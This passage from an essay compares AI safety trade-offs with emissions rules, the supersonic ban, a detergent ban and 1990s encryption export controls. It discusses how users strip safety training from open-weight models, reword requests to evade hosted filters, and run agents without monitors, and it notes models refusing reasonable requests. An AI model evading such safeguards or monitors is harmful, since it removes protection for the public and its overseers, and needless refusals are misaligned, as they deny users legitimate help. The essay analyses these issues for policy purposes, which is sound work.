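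Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, offer a better measure. They studied the standards of 1972 to 1981 and inferred the value of lost performance from used-car prices, since used-car buyers can choose between model years. Suppose two model years of the same car differ mainly in their pollution controls, and buyers pay $200 less (an invented figure) for the more tightly controlled one than its age and condition would suggest. The $200 is then an estimate of how much they dislike the slower, rougher engine. Other things also changed from year to year, such as petrol prices and safety equipment, so an estimate has to separate their effects.

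Bresnahan and Yao found that under the first standards of the 1970s, lost performance cost drivers more than the control equipment and extra fuel did. The additional cost of later standards was much lower than people had believed, because improved technology let manufacturers raise the quality of their cars again. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that when the limits tightened in 1975 and again from 1979 to 1981, manufacturers responded mostly with new equipment and made few changes to their cars' size or performance.

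If Bresnahan and Yao are right, adding up only what carmakers spent on equipment in the early 1970s would miss the largest cost of the rules, which fell mostly on drivers. The Census Bureau's survey of factories counts costs in the same way. That is reasonable for steel, but it would miss a good deal of the cost in an industry whose products got worse.

Drivers could recover lost power by ordering a bigger engine and paying for the extra petrol, so that part of the penalty passes the buy-back test. A bigger engine would not have stopped the car from stalling at traffic lights.

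### Trading power for fuel economy

The economist Christopher Knittel measured what a car gives up to gain something else. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how fuel economy depended on weight, horsepower and torque (the engine's turning force) from 1980 to 2006. In its simpler form, the relationship for passenger cars is roughly

miles per gallon = T × weight^(−0.39) × horsepower^(−0.26) × torque^(−0.08)

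where T stands for the technology of the year. The exponents are *elasticities*, which give the approximate percentage change in fuel economy when a feature rises by 1 percent. Across three versions of the model, Knittel puts the elasticity for weight between −0.37 and −0.41, for horsepower between −0.25 and −0.27, and for torque between −0.07 and −0.09. A car with 10 percent more horsepower therefore travels about 2.5 percent less far on a gallon. To improve fuel economy by 10 percent without new technology or a lighter car, a manufacturer would have to cut both power and torque by about a quarter.

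Knittel estimates that new technology could have raised fuel economy by nearly 60 percent between 1980 and 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. But petrol became cheaper, and buyers wanted things other than fuel economy. According to the EPA, the average new vehicle in 2005 had twice the horsepower of the average in 1980 and weighed 26 percent more, yet its fuel economy had risen only from 19.2 to 19.9 miles per gallon. Part of the reason is that trucks and SUVs had replaced many cars.

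Knittel concluded that carmakers could meet the 2007 fuel-economy standards by doing little more than halting the growth in weight and power. Under such a rule, buyers still miss out on the faster cars they would otherwise have had. But they don't have to buy a car that is worse than last year's, which probably makes the rule easier to accept.

AI models improve much faster than cars, so a developer could give up a substantial amount of capability and still release a better model than its previous one. But if a rival offers an unrestricted model at the same time, customers will compare the developer's new model with the rival's rather than with its predecessor.

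### The ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it creates. The resulting shock waves merge and reach the ground as a *sonic boom*, which people hear all along the flight path.

In 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public reaction to sonic booms by producing eight a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the agency logged more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage. During the trial, the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the country in 1973.

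The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains why the ban applied to speed when the concern was noise. In 1973, researchers couldn't say what level of sonic boom was acceptable, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. The agency therefore prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound without special permission, which mainly allowed testing.

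This capability penalty fails the buy-back test. An airline can add ordinary flights between New York and Los Angeles, but none will make the trip in half the time. Concorde, which crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, flew mostly over oceans because of the ban.

The ban is still weak evidence that governments will hold back a popular product. When the ban took effect, no airline was flying passengers across the United States at supersonic speed, and no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell. Economists doubted that the American project would ever have paid for itself, and only two airlines, both state-owned at the time, flew Concorde.

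The government is now trying to replace the 1973 ban. An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal it and set a noise standard by June 2027. The FAA announced its proposal on 30 June 2026 and said it would propose a second rule later that year. Under the June proposal, an aircraft could fly faster than sound if its boom raised the air pressure at ground level by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science puts Concorde's boom at about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times as strong. Operators would have to show, by measurement or modelling, that they could stay within the limit. In early October 2026 this was still a proposal, and the ban remained in force.

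### Dishwasher detergent in Spokane

Phosphates soften water and help remove grease, but in rivers they feed algae. When the algae rot, they use up oxygen that fish need. A 2006 Washington State law banned dishwasher detergents that contained more than a small amount of phosphate. The ban took effect in Spokane County in July 2008, and Mihailovich reports in *Welcome to the ban* that it took effect across the whole state in July 2010.

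Many of the replacement products worked badly in Spokane's hard water. The Vindicator's *Residents ignoring ban on dishwater detergent* describes shoppers whose dishes came out so greasy that they had to wash them again by hand. Rewashing takes some labour but makes up for the weaker detergent, so the penalty passes the buy-back test. Some people still preferred to drive to Idaho, where shops sold phosphate detergent. CBS News followed two women on the 70-mile round trip in *Soap Smuggling's "Thelma and Louise"*. They weren't breaking the law, because the ban covered selling phosphate detergent but not using it.

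Nobody seems to have counted how many people bought phosphate detergent outside the area covered by the ban. The manager of a Costco just across the border told The Spokesman-Review that his dishwasher detergent sales had risen by an estimated 10 percent. Extending the ban to the rest of Washington stopped people from buying phosphates in the next county, but they could still buy them in Idaho. Even so, the state's ecology department reported after ten months that the river was starting to benefit, according to the Spokane River Forum's *New dish soap regs reduce phosphate choking of the Spokane River*. A ban that some people avoid can still help when the harm depends on the total amount of pollution, but it would help much less against an AI system that a single person could use to cause a disaster.

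### Why the car rules held

The main difference between the car rules and the detergent ban is that buyers of new cars could not avoid the rules by shopping elsewhere. The limits applied to every manufacturer that sold new cars in the United States, including foreign ones. About a third of the petrol cars of 1981 and 1982 received waivers that doubled their carbon monoxide limit, and small American manufacturers could get a looser limit for nitrogen oxides, but nobody could legally sell a new car without controls. A driver who wanted the old performance had to find an old car, which would eventually wear out.

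AI customers are more like Spokane's shoppers. They can use a model hosted in another country without travelling, and a model they download doesn't wear out. A safety rule that covered only some developers would therefore probably drive away more customers than the detergent ban did, unless the government could also block access to the other developers' models.

It also helped that officials could measure a breach. A laboratory can run a car on rollers and weigh the pollutants in its exhaust, and a manufacturer faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits. The maximum fine was more than seven times the highest estimate of the controls' cost per car in 1981, even before adjusting the fine for inflation. Cheating made little sense for a company that expected to be caught, although Volkswagen later found a way to fool the test and some owners of diesel trucks removed their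 controls. A supersonic airliner would have been even harder to hide because people under its path would have heard it.

The detergent ban shows that being able to detect a breach doesn't guarantee enforcement. An inspector could find phosphates by reading the packet, but an official told the Spokane Journal of Business that the state's ecology department wasn't enforcing the ban and was relying partly on citizens to enforce it.

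### Did the rules last only because the loss was temporary?

A sceptic could say that American drivers tolerated worse cars only because the cars soon got better. If so, the car rules provide little evidence about a permanently weaker AI design.

The history of the deadlines supports the sceptic, because the government usually gave carmakers more time when they didn't have the technology. The strictest limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect five or six years late, once three-way converters were ready, and the limit on nitrogen oxides took effect 18 years late. This leniency may also have rewarded companies for doing little research. Chen and colleagues report that Chrysler spent only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford did, and that some people suspected it of stalling. AI developers could be tempted to do the same if a regulator promised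 to relax any rule that reduced capability.

On the other hand, Congress passed the 1970 Act before anyone knew how to meet its limits, and the first standards took effect while the loss of performance was still large. The government made drivers put up with worse cars for several years in the hope of a solution. The supersonic ban lasted for decades without a solution, though few people had much to lose from it. None of these rules deprived most customers, for decades, of an ability they already had and wanted to keep. A permanent ban on capable AI agents, imposed after businesses had come to depend on them, would do that.

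Whether engineers can recover lost performance depends partly on how closely the harm is tied to what customers want. Carbon monoxide did nothing to move a car, so a device in the exhaust pipe could remove it without affecting the car's motion. Phosphates in dishwasher detergent were harder to replace because the chemical that cleaned the plates also fed algae. The sonic boom of supersonic aircraft is a harder problem still because it comes from the speed passengers pay for, and engineers have spent decades trying to soften it.

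AI has both kinds of penalty. The accuracy that models lose in safety training looks more like the problem with car engines, and researchers have already recovered much of it. Giving up agency looks more like giving up supersonic flight, because the ability to act without supervision makes an AI system both useful and dangerous. Bengio's suggestion of using a non-agentic system to check an agent's actions is meant to work like a catalytic converter, by blocking harmful actions before the agent carries them out.

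## What happens when the owner can remove the safeguard?

Many owners remove the safeguard. Between 2009 and 2019, the owners of more than 550,000 American diesel pickup trucks illegally removed the emission controls or paid someone else to do it. Users of open-weight AI models can also remove safeguards, with less risk of getting caught. Developers can make that harder by controlling what a model learns, or they can keep the model on their own servers so that users never have a copy.

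### Why truck owners remove emission controls

The emission controls on a modern diesel pickup cost its owner money, use extra fuel or reduce power. A particulate filter traps soot from the exhaust. It slowly clogs, so the engine occasionally uses extra fuel to burn the soot away. Exhaust gas recirculation, which also made the petrol cars of the 1970s run badly, leaves soot in the engine's air intake and adds parts that can fail. Selective catalytic reduction sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The driver has to keep buying the fluid, and the truck may slow to a very low speed without it.

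The owner of a diesel pickup pays for its emissions controls, while everyone nearby gets the cleaner air. According to the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), some people remove the controls to save money and time on maintenance, and others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck.

Since the 1980s, manufacturers had more than doubled the standard horsepower and torque of diesel pickups while cutting their nitrogen oxide emissions by about 98%. Some owners still wanted the extra performance that the emission controls prevented.

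Companies sold owners *defeat devices*, which are hardware or software that switches off or weakens a vehicle's emission controls. The EPA identified 32 manufacturers with 57 product lines of engine software for disabling the controls on these pickups. Websites and repair shops sold the products, and invoices showed sales of software or parts in all 50 states and about 83 percent of counties.

### How the EPA counted the altered trucks

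Part of this trade was secretive, and its business records were incomplete. The EPA used sales records that its investigators had collected in civil cases over about five years. It counted only pickups that weighed between 8,500 and 14,000 pounds fully loaded and whose controls had been completely removed or disabled. Sellers usually locked each copy of the software to a single vehicle, so the agency treated one sale as one altered truck.

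This gave 352,109 trucks. For some products, the EPA had figures only from distributors, so it assumed that they had made 25, 50 or 75 percent of all sales and scaled up. For example, if distributors had sold 300 copies and the agency assumed this was 75 percent of the total, it counted 400. This raised the count to 557,478 trucks, or about 15 percent of the diesel pickups of that size that came with emission controls. More than a third of that total comes from a rough assumption, and the share without it is 9 percent.

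The agency then estimated the extra pollution as

number of trucks × miles left to drive × (emissions per mile without controls − emissions per mile with them)

In laboratory tests, trucks without emission controls emitted roughly 8 to 10 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A modern truck with working controls emits about 0.2 grams. If an altered truck emits 9 grams per mile and has 100,000 miles left, it will release an extra 880 kilograms, or nearly one US ton. The EPA estimated that all the altered trucks together would release about 570,000 extra tons over the rest of their lives, which is also about a ton each. It calculated that this was equivalent to adding more than 9 million diesel pickups with working controls to the roads.

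DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) describes the study as apparently the first attempt in any country to measure the scale of such tampering. The EPA cautioned that the study was not a nationwide estimate. It left out 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data, trucks with only partly disabled controls, and all other types of vehicle. Some buyers may never have installed the products they bought, which would make the true number lower.

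Worn-out equipment doesn't explain most of the tampering. About half of it happened by the time the truck was three years old.

### Pursuing the sellers

The Clean Air Act forbids anyone from removing a vehicle's emission controls and forbids companies from making, selling or installing defeat devices. Federal officials have mostly pursued the companies and left individual owners to the states, partly because there are far fewer companies than owners. All 557,478 trucks in the EPA's estimate used products from just 28 manufacturers, or nearly 20,000 trucks per manufacturer.

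Fines are also more likely to deter a company than an individual owner. In 2020, an individual could face a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for altering a truck. If removing the controls saved the owner a hypothetical $1,000, the maximum penalty would outweigh the saving only if the owner had more than about a one in five chance of having to pay it. A seller faced up to $4,819 for every device, so a company that had sold 10,000 of them risked a penalty of about $48 million.

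In the few years up to late 2020, the EPA settled or won more than 70 civil cases covering over a million devices. The EPA (2020) linked the products of three of the companies, all based around Spokane, to at least 49 million pounds of extra emissions.

Sellers of defeat devices now face less legal risk. On 21 January 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to drop their criminal cases over the devices and bring no more. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. The EPA's head of enforcement gave his staff a similar instruction about emission-control software. Two months earlier, President Trump had pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for conspiring to disable the controls on diesel trucks.

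The legal dispute is over what the law requires after a truck is sold. In an appeal against one conviction, defence lawyers argued that the Clean Air Act doesn't require anyone to maintain the software that monitors emission controls, so tampering with it can only be a civil offence. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed, arguing that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the limits in everyday use as well as when new. The Justice Department sided with the defence before the appeals court had ruled.

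The government can still seek civil penalties, as E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* notes, but at least one company has already benefited from the change. In March 2026, Rudy's Performance Parts was released from the rest of its probation and criminal fines, according to its law firm, Sidley (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the EPA's count since 2020, so it is hard to tell whether weaker enforcement has led to more tampering.

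### Making the truck depend on its safeguard

Another way to discourage tampering is to make the product work badly without its safeguard. The EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* explains that nearly all diesel road trucks sold since 2010 have used the fluid, and that the truck's software can cut its speed to as little as five miles per hour if the fluid runs out. The catalyst that uses the fluid is still a separable safeguard, but neglecting it can make the truck nearly unusable.

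The weakness of this approach is false alarms. In a fact sheet, the EPA (2026) acknowledged that a faulty sensor can trigger a power cut when the truck has plenty of fluid and no emissions problem. A sensor error in 2021 led to an industry-wide recall. Drivers who were willing to buy the fluid then had a reason to want the whole system removed.

The EPA has been relaxing the power cuts since August 2025, when it issued new guidance to manufacturers. FleetOwner's *Trump EPA weakens DEF derates* reports that under this guidance a new heavy truck could run normally for up to 650 miles or 10 hours after a fault, with milder cuts after that. The agency also urged manufacturers to update the software on existing trucks, but it can't legally require them to.

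In July 2026, the EPA proposed ending the power cuts on new trucks altogether and relying on dashboard lights and sounds instead. The limit on nitrogen oxides would stay the same, as Truck News' *EPA proposes tweaks to NOx rule, end of DEF deratements* explains, but the agency would drop a planned extension of manufacturers' warranties. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association welcomed the end of the power cuts but objected to the shorter warranties, according to The Trucker's *EPA’s proposed regulations spark immediate reactions from trucking industry experts*. The objection is reasonable, since an owner whose repairs are free has less reason to remove the equipment. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November 2026, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

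The EPA estimates in its fact sheet, *Proposed Rule* (2026), that the whole package would save $12 billion. KVPR's *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* (2026) cites agency figures showing that heavy trucks would emit 4.2 percent more nitrogen oxides in 2030 than under the current rules, and 11.6 percent more by 2055.

Environmental groups expect much worse if drivers stop buying the fluid. In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), the Natural Resources Defense Council and seven other groups estimate that if only 2 percent of heavy trucks ran without it, total emissions between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38 percent. If a fraction f of trucks each emit k times as much as a normal truck, total emissions rise by f(k − 1). With f at 2 percent, a rise of 38 percent means that each of those trucks emits about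 20 times the normal amount. The 2 percent is an assumption by opponents of the proposal, but it illustrates how a few owners can undo much of the emissions reduction that the others achieve.

### Safeguards in a downloaded AI model

Like the truck owner, someone who downloads an open-weight AI model can remove the safeguards its developers trained into it, and doing so costs little.

Safety training changes the model's weights, but in practice it is closer to a separable safeguard than a built-in one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training a finished model to behave differently rarely removes what it already knows. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and safety training mostly stops the model from using it. Safety training could therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy, as it did in *Safety Tax*, and still leave a safeguard that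 users can remove.

Most people who want to remove a model's safeguards probably have no harmful purpose, just as few pickup owners who removed their emissions controls wanted to create smog. They may be tired of a model that refuses reasonable requests. But their demand encourages somebody to produce an unrestricted version, which the few people who do intend harm can also use. Overly strict safeguards may therefore make the problem worse.

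Suppliers would also be harder to pursue than they were with trucks. The companies selling defeat devices had bank accounts and invoices, and they locked each copy of their software to one vehicle so that the next customer would have to buy another. Someone who alters an AI model can give it away anonymously, and anyone can copy the file.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

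O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). They used unfiltered text for one model, but for the others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

The filter first checked documents for a list of suspect terms. More than 90 percent contained too few to need further checks. A small AI classifier could then review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. The full two-stage filter needed less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model.

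The researchers tested the models on harmless but related biology instead of instructions for making weapons, assuming that a model that couldn't answer these questions couldn't give those instructions either. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models given the best available safety training afterwards. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

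Researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The safeguard held through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, which matters because companies often adapt open-weight models to their own work.

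But 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the models. If the safeguard were built in completely, removing it would take something like a full training run, and the experiment doesn't come close to testing that. O'Brien and colleagues accept that somebody able to do a little retraining could do much more for little extra money. They think obtaining good material would be harder. The biology texts and test questions they used, together with related sets, cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

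Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt. Adding a second kind of safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. The models tested were small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and were weaker than other open models of their size, so a much more capable model might fill the gaps in its knowledge more easily.

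Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, which a developer can remove, while tendencies such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests don't depend on specific knowledge.

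### Choosing between a cheap safeguard and a lasting one

A separate filter supplied with an open-weight model would leave the model's abilities intact, but users could run the model without it. If the model itself lacks certain knowledge, every copy of the file has the same gaps, but this also affects users with a good reason to want the missing information.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that this penalty can be small for most users, because the model lost only a narrow area of knowledge. It would matter more to a gene-therapy researcher, because the biology test covered viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry new genes into a patient's cells.

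The researcher could recover some of the lost ability by giving the model relevant papers, since the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. The penalty therefore partly passes the buy-back test. But an attacker with the same papers could recover that ability too. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is reasonable for simple facts, but less reassuring for a model that can combine hundreds of papers and explain them to a beginner.

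The trade-off looks much worse for AI agents. An agent plans and uses tools with the same general skills that make it good at coding or running a business, so a developer can't remove the dangerous abilities by removing a small set of training documents. A built-in safeguard against dangerous actions might have to make the agent worse at everything. A separable safeguard, such as the monitor Bengio proposes, would keep the agent useful, but someone who had downloaded both could run the agent without the monitor.

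### How far do hosted models solve the problem?

Customers of a hosted model can't remove its filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, just as people who buy electricity can't remove the power station's scrubber. So a regulator can concentrate on a small number of companies that have money to lose. The developer can also repair a faulty safeguard for every customer at once, whereas the EPA can only ask manufacturers to update trucks already on the road, and nobody can recall every copy of a published model.

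The AI case still differs from the industrial one in some ways. Electricity customers can't turn off a power plant's scrubber, but an AI customer can try to word a request so that the filters miss it, and O'Brien and colleagues expect some of these attempts to succeed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its filters. The developer could also secretly weaken its own safeguards, much as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests, so a regulator would still need some way to check them.

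Filtering the training data would help if someone stole the weights, because the stolen model would lack the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep that knowledge in a separate database and let the hosted model use it only for trusted customers. The gene-therapy researcher would then regain most of the lost ability after passing an identity check.

Hosting a model does not restrict access to capable models that other developers publish. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, safeguards on the leading hosted models would delay wide access to an equally capable unprotected model by at most a year, unless governments also restricted what developers could release. People had no similar way to avoid paying for scrubbers, because a power station cannot be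 copied and distributed like model weights.

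## What happened when the United States required weaker encryption in exported software?

In the 1990s, US export rules required American companies to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad. A student broke a message encrypted this way in eight days. The rules slowed the spread of strong encryption, but foreign powers and determined users had it anyway, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Fifteen years later, many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which exposed their visitors to attack.

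The case resembles AI because a government imposed a capability penalty for the sake of national security, on a product that anyone could copy.

### How key length works

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical method and a secret number called a *key*. The method is often public, so the message stays private only if nobody else can find the key. If there are few enough possible keys, an eavesdropper can try each one until the text becomes readable.

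A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values. A 128-bit key has 2^128, which is 2^88 times as many, or about 300 million billion billion times. The student's computer, in 1996, tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
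|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

A computer a million times faster could try every 56-bit key in about a day, but it still could not search all the 128-bit keys in any practical amount of time.

### Encryption as a munition

The US government put encryption products on its list of munitions, so companies needed the State Department's permission to export them. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption because it hindered American spying on foreign communications. Licensing also let them see what companies were developing. The State Department had no deadline for its decisions, companies couldn't challenge them in court, and its reasons for them were sometimes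 classified.

In 1992, the government agreed with a software trade association to apply the Commerce Department's easier rules to mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The committee found no analytical basis for the figure of 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get stronger encryption, and no law limited what Americans could use within the country.

Many Americans got the weak version too. Netscape sold a boxed web browser in the United States and Canada with keys of up to 128 bits. But foreigners could reach its download site, so the browser it offered there had only export-strength encryption. Downloading was more convenient, and more Americans used the weak version than the strong one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace it, but the committee expected many wouldn't.

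A company could avoid weakening its American product by maintaining two versions. Writing the second version was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting it cost much more. Many companies avoided this compliance cost by selling everyone the weaker product. About half of their sales were abroad, so they had little reason to build a separate version for Americans. An AI developer might likewise find it easier to apply one large country's safety rule to all its customers than to run two models.

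The weakness of 40-bit keys soon became public. In the summer of 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez took up a challenge to decrypt an order sent to Netscape's online shop with a fictitious name and address. Using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, he found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half of the possible keys. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

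### Could foreign customers get strong encryption elsewhere?

Critics of the rules said that foreign customers could easily buy strong encryption from other countries. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But that figure included American products, and the company had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it had identified. The National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign ones and found serious flaws. One British program accepted a key of a single character. The committee didn't think comparable American products were any safer on average.

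Most of these foreign products only encrypted data. Customers generally wanted encryption inside a word processor, browser or email program, and a government study found no foreign general-purpose software that included it. A customer could buy a separate encryption program to use alongside the American software, so the capability penalty passed the buy-back test for anyone willing to take the trouble. Most people weren't willing, and the committee concluded that the rules had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world. It added that few Americans used encryption either, so the rules were probably only part of the explanation.

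The rules worked much less well against the people American intelligence agencies most wanted to monitor. Major powers developed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice. A similar rule for AI, like Spokane's detergent ban, would do little to stop the few users who could cause the most harm.

Individuals could also get strong encryption free. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him until early 1996 but never charged him. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's *source code*, the instructions that programmers write and read, as a printed book, and the government didn't stop the book from leaving the country. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. Vermeer cites such free encryption software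 as something the government tried and failed to restrict.

### How much did American companies lose?

It is well documented that the rules limited foreign sales of American encryption, but not by how much. One trade group reported $160 million in known losses for 1993. Another said that year that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was "at risk", which does not mean companies had lost it. A third group predicted that in 2000 the rules could affect up to $6 billion in sales of encryption products and up to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems that went with them.

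The National Research Council's committee estimated that the market affected by the export rules was worth anywhere from a few hundred million to tens of billions of dollars a year. People buy a spreadsheet program to work with numbers, so it is hard to say how many would refuse one because of weak encryption. A foreign customer who rejects an American bid may also dislike the price, and one who never asks for a bid leaves no record.

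Vermeer, citing the committee's study, says there is some evidence of significant harm to the American software industry because foreign companies took market share. The study offers limited support for this. The committee expected the danger to grow but wrote that foreign companies had not yet filled the gap left by American products.

AI developers who objected to a capability penalty would be in a similar position. They could show what they had spent on testing or auditors, but would have to guess how many customers left because the model was weaker. Regulators should therefore expect wide disagreement about the cost, even if everyone is honest.

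### Why the government gave up the rules

Tech Monitor reported that the committee recommended allowing easy export of products with 56-bit keys and raising the limit as technology improved. In October 1996, the Clinton administration moved oversight of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop, within two years, a *key recovery* system, which lets the authorities obtain a spare key.

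Businesses and privacy groups distrusted the idea, and the administration dropped that condition in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. New regulations followed in January 2000.

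Meanwhile, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules in court. He had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it at conferences. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page from the digital-rights group EFF, he first had to submit his ideas to the government, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence.

On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate with one another. Internet Library reports that Judge Bright, who joined the majority, saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code often isn't expressive, and suggested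 that the Supreme Court might review the case.

The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein* ruling, often cited as having established that code is speech, lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the court ordered it withdrawn so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Other courts had disagreed about whether to treat encryption code as expression or as a working device, a question that later arose over computer files for making guns.

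The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but the government had relaxed the rules twice before the appeals court ruled. Vermeer puts more weight on a breakdown in agreement. In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, persuaded many academics that some review of encryption research was legitimate. But as banks, shops and hospitals moved online, they needed encryption too, and companies felt excluded from the decisions.

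### The weak encryption that stayed behind

Browsers and websites agree on a type of encryption at the start of each secure connection. In the 1990s, developers made export-grade encryption one of the options in the standard. Many websites kept supporting it long after the export rules changed.

In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited websites' continued support for export-grade encryption. The attacker must first get between a visitor and a website on the network, for example by controlling a wireless hotspot. The attacker then alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit public key, the longest that the old rules allowed, and many browsers accepted it because of a flaw. The key is the product of two large prime numbers, and an attacker who works them out can read everything the visitor sends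 and change what the visitor sees.

Websites usually generated one export-grade key and reused it until the server restarted, so breaking that key once could expose many visitors. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the key of the NSA's website. This let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's network.

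Another group announced a related attack, Logjam, that May. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) traces it to a flaw in the standard itself, which affected every modern browser. The attack targets a different method of agreeing on a key, in which both computers use the same large prime number. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

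The table combines the Logjam results with daily scans for FREAK by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). It shows the share of web servers that were at risk:

| Servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | – |

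Logjam also affected 14.8 percent of mail servers that used a common form of encryption. In *Attack of the week* (2015), Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green estimates that the table's second row covers about 14 million sites, so roughly 5 million accepted export-grade keys. None of these figures measures actual attacks. Operators disabled the old option on many servers within days, which suggests that hardly anyone still needed it and that nobody had thought to remove it.

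Vermeer notes that as late as 2023, researchers linked export-grade encryption to flaws in TETRA, a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Strong encryption protected the people who used it, so the government put them at risk by requiring a weaker version. An AI safety rule would instead weaken a model because its abilities could hurt people. The FREAK and Logjam attacks are therefore poor evidence that less capable AI would endanger its users. The comparison is closer for AI that finds flaws in software so that its owners can repair them, because weakening that AI could leave those owners exposed.

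Encryption was also unusually hard to control because one programmer could write strong encryption and an ordinary computer could run it. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a government can track more easily than software. Control becomes harder once the developer publishes the model's weights.

Vermeer's comparison of encryption with three other technologies shows how unusual it was:

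| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Decreasingly | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, and Vermeer accepts that views of its military uses have changed since then.

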